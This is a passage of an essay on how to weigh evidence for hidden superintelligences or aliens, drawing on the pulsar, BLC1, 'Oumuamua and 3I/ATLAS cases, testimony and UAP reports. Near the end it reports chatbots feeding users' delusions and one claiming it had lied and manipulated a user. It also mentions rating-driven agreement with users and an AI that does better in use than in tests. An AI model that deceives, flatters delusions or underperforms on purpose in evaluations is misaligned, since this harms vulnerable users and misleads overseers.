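In the article, Kent says that people should take such dangers seriously and dismiss them only after convincing themselves that the dangers are negligible. This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's rule, which requires evidence before any consideration. Nobody could follow Kent's advice as a general policy, because there isn't time to refute every conceivable danger. The advice is more reasonable for a few broad possibilities that bear on a real decision. Kent was partly concerned with one such decision,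 whether humanity should advertise its existence to the galaxy.

### Filing an idea away

A commenter in *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* proposes filing the thought away until evidence appears, which is a middle course. The commenter adds that this is not the same as thinking about the idea. For the proposal to work, someone would have to record the idea, why it was shelved, what would reopen it, and who would notice. Here is what a record might look like for one kind of agent.

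| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| The idea | An inactive alien machine is sitting on an asteroid |
| Why nobody is pursuing it | No observation favours it, and a special search would cost more than it seems to be worth |
| What would reopen it | An object that natural processes are very unlikely to produce, or a much cheaper search |
| Who would notice | Teams that already study asteroids for other reasons |

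The reason for shelving an idea affects what would justify reconsidering it. If a $10 million search for aliens has an expected benefit of $100,000, it isn't worth doing. If a new instrument cuts the cost to $50,000, the search becomes worthwhile even without new evidence about aliens. Someone reading a record that mentioned only the lack of evidence wouldn't know that a lower cost could change the decision.

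Yudkowsky might object to the record itself, because he warns against dwelling on confirming observations that could happen but haven't, and the third line of the table describes one. He could also ask why this idea deserves a record when a trillion others have none. Peirce was more relaxed about such lists, writing that proposing a hypothesis "commits us to nothing" and merely adds it to a "docket of cases to be tried".

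Recording what evidence would support an idea is harmless if it lets people stop thinking about the idea, but not if they treat the record as a reason to believe it. The entries can be broad. A note about any artificial object on an asteroid takes no more effort than a note about one left by aliens who want to study human religion, and it covers far more possibilities.

### Who would notice?

If everyone stops thinking about an idea, they may fail to recognise evidence for it. In 1965 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had a faint background noise in their antenna that they couldn't eliminate, and suspected the pigeons living in it. They had noticed the noise without any theory of the early universe, but the explanation came from other physicists, who had worked out that the Big Bang should have left such radiation behind.

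The objection is therefore partly right. People can detect an anomaly without having the right hypothesis, but somebody has to connect the anomaly to the hypothesis. That doesn't require everyone to keep the hypothesis in mind. Fischer describes a distinction between thinking a line of research is worthwhile for science and thinking you should do it yourself. A few people who know which hypotheses have been recorded may be enough, if those who find anomalies know whom to ask.

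The discoverers of pulsars had no formal system for weighing unlikely ideas, but they considered an alien transmitter for a few weeks and then set the idea aside. They nicknamed the first pulsar LGM, for "little green men", because its pulses were so regular. When they found a second source in a different part of the sky, a natural explanation became much more likely.

This would be harder to arrange for a superintelligence whose makers had misjudged it. The people who test and use the system every day would be most likely to see the evidence, but they might record a strange result as an ordinary fault, and a file they had never seen would not help them.

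### What never comes out of the file

If we keep a hypothesis on file until observation settles it, an undetectable agent will stay there forever. No other method would do better, but we should record that the agent is undetectable rather than promise to reconsider when evidence appears. Peirce similarly thought that nobody should accept a hypothesis that makes no testable predictions, unless they mark it as a mere convenience for thinking.

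The mark should also include the reason the agent is undetectable. An agent too faint for present telescopes is only undetected, and a better telescope could detect it. Someone might discover that an agent they had classed as undetectable would leave a trace, or find a new argument that changes its prior. Either would be a good reason to correct the record, even though the agent had done nothing.

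A sceptic could still say that filing an idea away is a polite way of dismissing it. The LessWrong commenter's version is open to this objection because it named nobody to keep watch, and its condition for reopening the question, "improbable events with no apparent likely cause", is too broad to use. An event with a one in a million chance of happening to each person each day happens to about 8,000 people every day. Nobody could investigate every case, and most would have nothing to do with a superintelligence.

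One way to tell whether people have filed an idea for later or dismissed it is to set a date for reviewing the record. By then, someone should be able to say which observations they checked and whether the resources needed for a search had changed. If nobody is willing to do that, they have dismissed the idea. Dismissal is sensible for most of the countless possible hidden agents, and it doesn't need to be documented.

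## What observation or report should reopen the question?

An improbable event with no apparent likely cause would usually be very weak evidence of a hidden superintelligence. One commenter in *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* was waiting for such an event, but a one-in-a-thousand event has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a thousand independent trials. Even if a hidden agent were certain to cause one, seeing at least one in those trials would multiply the odds that the agent exists by only about 1.6 (1/0.63).

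| Number of trials | Chance of at least one such event without an agent | Most it can multiply the odds by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.00005 | practically zero |

People who notice a coincidence rarely know which row applies, because they didn't count the occasions on which nothing odd happened. If they name the event and the occasion in advance, there is only one trial, so the top row applies. It can also apply when the same thing happens again in the same place, because the first event showed where to look and the repeat had only one chance to occur.

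Repeating a strange reading doesn't rule out an ordinary cause that would also repeat. Suppose chance alone would produce the reading once in a billion times, but a faulty instrument would produce it once in 50. The reading can then multiply the odds of a hidden superintelligence by no more than about 50, and a faulty instrument may well give the same reading tomorrow. Investigators have to rule out such faults, which is usually most of their work.

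### The first pulsar

*The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) recounts how Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed some odd "scruff" on her telescope's charts in August 1967. By the end of the month she had seen that it returned whenever the same stars were overhead, about four minutes earlier each day. Human interference usually keeps to clock time, so this pointed to a source in the sky. In late November a faster recorder showed that the scruff was a series of pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. In December the group found that the signal filled only a narrow band of frequencies, which swept downwards like a military radar, and that its source was smaller than about 5,000 kilometres.

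Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, reasoned that aliens would probably live on a planet, whose motion around its star would slightly change the spacing of the pulses. He began timing the pulses around 11 December and found no such change. On 21 December Bell found a second source. She later said it was very unlikely that "two lots of little green men" would choose the same improbable frequency and the same time to signal the same planet.

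If a new kind of natural object had an even chance of turning up twice, and two civilisations had one chance in a thousand of behaving so similarly, the second source would have divided the odds of aliens by 500. The second source was weaker evidence against a single superintelligence that had spread to many stars, since it might build identical beacons. Such a superintelligence might also not live on a planet, so Hewish's test could have missed it.

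A colleague, Peter Scheuer, showed that thin gas between the stars would make a broad natural pulse look like a narrow, sweeping one. The group had dropped the alien explanation by the first week of January, shortly before Hewish thought of neutron stars. The evidence for it had gone, which was reason enough to drop it before they had a complete natural explanation.

### One signal in four million

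In 2019 the Breakthrough Listen project pointed the Parkes radio telescope in Australia at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for 26 hours. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team's software recorded 4,172,702 narrowband signals. Only 5,160 appeared when the telescope was pointing at the star and disappeared when it pointed elsewhere. One survived all the later checks, and the team called it BLC1.

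If interference could pass every filter just once in four million times, a search as large as the one that found BLC1 would turn up about one such signal. BLC1 was impressive only when considered alone. No known natural object produces such a narrow signal, it lasted about five hours, and its frequency drifted smoothly, as it would if the transmitter were on a moving planet.

Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* how they identified BLC1 as interference. They observed the star again in 2020 and 2021 and detected nothing at that frequency, but an alien transmitter might have stopped. Searching the original data for other signals that drifted in the same way was more useful. They found 36 close lookalikes and another 27 that were mirror images. All of these also appeared when the telescope was pointing away from the star,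 so they were interference. The gaps between BLC1 and some of the lookalikes were multiples of about 2 megahertz, a common frequency for the clocks in digital electronics. BLC1 was a by-product of mixed signals from human devices, and it seemed to come from the star because it happened to fade when the telescope pointed away.

Sheikh's team turned their work into a ten-step checklist, which includes testing the equipment, searching old data for similar signals and observing the target with other instruments. They also recommend using two telescopes far apart at the same time, since local interference is unlikely to reach both.

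### Objects from other stars

'Oumuamua, discovered in 2017, was the first known object to enter the solar system from another star. Its brightness varied more than tenfold as it tumbled, and it sped away from the Sun slightly faster than gravity alone could explain, with no visible comet's tail. Shmuel Bialy and the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb argued in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?* (2018) that sunlight could be pushing it if it was extremely thin. One possibility they raised was a light sail, a sheet that catches sunlight to propel a spacecraft, now drifting as debris.

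Loeb's main argument for taking an artificial origin seriously, in *On the Possibility of an Artificial Origin for 'Oumuamua* (2021), is that every natural explanation required a kind of object nobody had seen before. That is a fair reason not to be too confident in any one of them, but nobody had seen an alien light sail either, so the novelty counts against both kinds of explanation. People who start with different priors will still disagree.

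Other evidence does distinguish between them. *Observable tests for the light-sail scenario of interstellar objects* (2022) explains that a tumbling sail would drift sideways and vary enormously in brightness, and could vanish when edge-on to the sunlight. 'Oumuamua never faded that far. *The Natural History of 'Oumuamua* (2019), a review by the astronomers of the 'Oumuamua ISSI Team, found that escaping gas could account for the acceleration. It also points out that 'Oumuamua's orbit closely matched a prediction for natural interstellar objects that other researchers had published nearly eight months before the discovery. Those researchers could not have tailored their prediction to 'Oumuamua, but the match is weaker evidence than the brightness because many artificial objects could also have had such an orbit.

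The third known interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, shows what can go wrong when people choose which features count as surprising after seeing them. In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) listed nine considerations in favour of an alien craft within weeks of the object's discovery in July 2025. They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and said that they didn't necessarily believe the hypothesis. They put the chance of its path lying so close to the plane of the planets at 0.2%, and of its passing so near Venus, Mars and Jupiter at 0.005%. They also counted the Sun hiding it from Earth at its closest approach to the Sun (a chance of about 7%), so both passing near planets and being hidden from us were treated as evidence for the hypothesis.

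The figure of 0.005% is the product of the chances of three alignments, 5.5%, 4.0% and 2.2%. But three unremarkable chances also have a small product, and the probability of getting one this low from three random alignments is about 0.3%. If any three of the eight planets could have been picked, the probability that the best three would give a product this low is about 4%. Calling the approach to Venus "near" is also generous, since the object came no closer to it than about two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

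Two of the other considerations depended on early observations. Hibberd and colleagues noted that nobody had detected gas coming from the object, and that it would have to be about 20 kilometres wide if it lacked a comet's bright cloud. According to *The evolution of exocomets and their source populations* (2026), astronomers later found carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide and water around it, and the Hubble Space Telescope showed that its solid centre is only 1.2 kilometres across.

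The paper made a dated prediction, which people who suspect hidden agents seldom do. If 3I/ATLAS or a probe from it was going to intercept the Earth, the best arrival dates were between 21 November and 5 December 2025. Nothing came, which counts against a craft heading for us, but not against one passing through or one on its way to Jupiter, a possibility the paper also considered.

*Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) reports 471,198 narrow signals from 18 December. Nine passed the automatic filter, and all nine were human interference. The search would have detected a steady transmitter of a tenth of a watt, weaker than a mobile phone. The limit for Proxima Centauri was 1.9 billion watts, so an object inside the solar system is a far better target, although a silent machine would still have escaped detection.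 *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) reports another search that found nothing. IBTimes UK's *NASA Issues Final Verdict on 3I/ATLAS Comet Following Alien Spaceship Theories* quotes Loeb as conceding that the object is "most likely a comet of natural origin", though he wanted longer observations from several directions.

Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects*, think the three known interstellar objects are too few to show what is normal. They expect the new Rubin Observatory to find between 6 and 51 more over the next decade. If one suddenly changed course without giving off more gas, that would deserve immediate attention. Astronomers tracking a supposed asteroid by radar once saw its orbit change dramatically, because it was actually WIND, a NASA spacecraft, which had fired its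 thrusters while they were watching.

### What a witness is worth

Most claims about hidden agents come to us as testimony. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. This means the chance of a false report has to be smaller than the prior probability of the event. If the prior is one in a billion and a witness would wrongly report such an event one time in a million, the odds after hearing the witness are still about a thousand to one against it.

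Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's work on probability, objected that we readily believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number, though any given number is very unlikely to win. He was right about lotteries. If there are a million tickets and the newspaper gets the number wrong 1% of the time, its mistakes are spread so widely that it hardly ever prints any particular number by mistake. The odds that the printed number is correct are about 99 to 1. Mistakes about hidden agents cluster, because people who misread a light, a dream or a coincidence tend to arrive at the same few ideas, such as spirits, aliens and secret watchers, so false reports of them are common.

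Two independent witnesses of the kind in Hume's case would turn odds of a billion to one against into odds of about a thousand to one in favour. But witnesses who have talked to each other, or watched the same films, are not independent.

In 2023, a NASA-appointed panel on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, formerly called UFOs) found no reason to conclude that any were extraterrestrial, and said most of the data was too poor to establish what they were. In March 2024, the US Defense Department's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) published a review of government investigations since 1945. The office found no evidence that any sighting was of alien technology, and traced claims about a secret programme to study captured alien craft largely to a small group of people repeating one another's accounts.

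AARO's annual report later that year covered 757 new reports. The office had closed 118 cases as ordinary things such as balloons, birds and drones, and thought 21 deserved further analysis. Many others lacked enough data to investigate. Some sightings would remain unexplained even if nothing unusual were flying over the United States, because witnesses are often far away and cameras often out of focus. Unsolved cases are therefore very weak evidence of anything unusual. The evidence would be stronger if the best-recorded cases were the hardest to explain.

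### When missing evidence counts in favour

Someone who thinks the Defense Department is hiding aliens won't be reassured by a Defense Department report. Brian Keeley's essay *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) grants that it isn't always foolish to expect false or missing evidence, because conspirators, unlike the stars astronomers study, try to mislead investigators. But Keeley thinks that as each inquiry finds nothing, the believer has to add the inquiry to the plot, then the journalists who accept its findings, then the experts they consult. Eventually the theory requires distrust of so many people and institutions that the believer has little reason left to trust anything, including the sources that suggested the plot.

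Missing evidence can occasionally be evidence of a cover-up. One of President Nixon's White House tapes has a gap of eighteen and a half minutes where there should be a conversation, and such a gap is more likely if somebody erased the recording. But missing evidence supports a cover-up only where we would otherwise expect a record to exist, and we have no such expectation of alien bodies in museums.

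### Seeing minds that aren't there

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one of the first 34 people they asked to describe it talked about the shapes as if they were living things, usually people chasing or fighting. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking the wind for a predator does less harm than mistaking a predator for the wind. He thought this might help explain belief in gods and spirits.

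The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Believers in the paranormal have been more likely than sceptics to see a walking figure in randomly moving dots. But if the detector evolved to protect us from predators, frightened people should see more agents, and Maij, van Schie and van Elk found little support for this in a series of experiments published in 2019. Culture and upbringing may matter more than any special detector. For judging testimony, why people report agents that aren't there matters less than the fact that they often do.

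This tendency now extends to chatbots, which can reply. In June 2025 the *New York Times* described a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the idea that we live in a simulation. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. When he later challenged it, it replied that it had lied and manipulated him. That confession was no more reliable than the original story. A young mother in the same article asked ChatGPT whether it could connect her to a higher plane, as a Ouija board is supposed to, and came to believe that she was talking to non-physical beings.

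Clinicians have reported similar cases. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that a chatbot was helping her communicate with her dead brother. She had also been taking stimulants and going without sleep, so we can't tell from her case how much the chatbot contributed.

Chatbots' training and users' prompts can explain all of these conversations without a hidden mind. Developers train chatbots on an enormous amount of human writing, including many stories about awakened machines and messages from beyond. They then adjust the chatbots using ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A user who asks whether someone is secretly there is prompting the chatbot to continue a familiar story.

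The number of users matters too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, though OpenAI didn't claim that ChatGPT had caused their symptoms or that they all believed in hidden minds. Suppose ordinary chatbots convinced one user in 100,000 each week that a secret intelligence was speaking. That would be 8,000 people a week. If a real one then began speaking to somebody, that person's account would sound like the other 8,000.

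A private announcement that strangers can't check is weak evidence of a hidden superintelligence, because one that wanted to be believed could easily give its listener something checkable, and one that wanted to stay hidden would presumably not announce itself.

### What would be enough

Reopening the question takes much less evidence than believing that an undetected superintelligence exists. Ten bits of evidence would raise a probability of one in a billion only to about one in a million, but that might justify an inexpensive search. The table lists observations that would probably provide at least ten bits, once someone had ruled out the ordinary causes in the right-hand column.

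| Kind of agent | What should reopen the question | What to exclude first |
|---|---|---|
| A secret machine on Earth | A leaker provides solutions to problems that no known person or machine can solve, and outsiders confirm them | A hoax, or a known AI system that somebody used privately |
| An AI whose makers have misjudged it | It repeatedly succeeds in ordinary use at tasks that it fails in tests | Better supporting software, help from users, or answers in its training data |
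| A machine from elsewhere | An object changes course with no escaping gas, or distant telescopes receive the same narrow signal from one point in the sky | Human spacecraft, interference, or an unfamiliar kind of comet |
| An agent that steers events | A sealed list, written beforehand, names the outcomes of many draws | Fraud, or many other lists that nobody kept |
| The maker of a simulation | A message correctly predicts random events that laboratories have yet to record | Fraud, hacked equipment, or a powerful agent inside our universe |

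The last two rows show why excluding ordinary causes matters so much. A message that correctly predicted 40 random binary events would provide 40 bits of evidence against luck. But if there were one chance in 10,000 that somebody had tampered with the experiment, the message could provide only about 13 bits in favour of a simulator. Having a rival laboratory run the test with its own equipment would help rule out tampering, which another thousand correct predictions in the same laboratory would hardly do.
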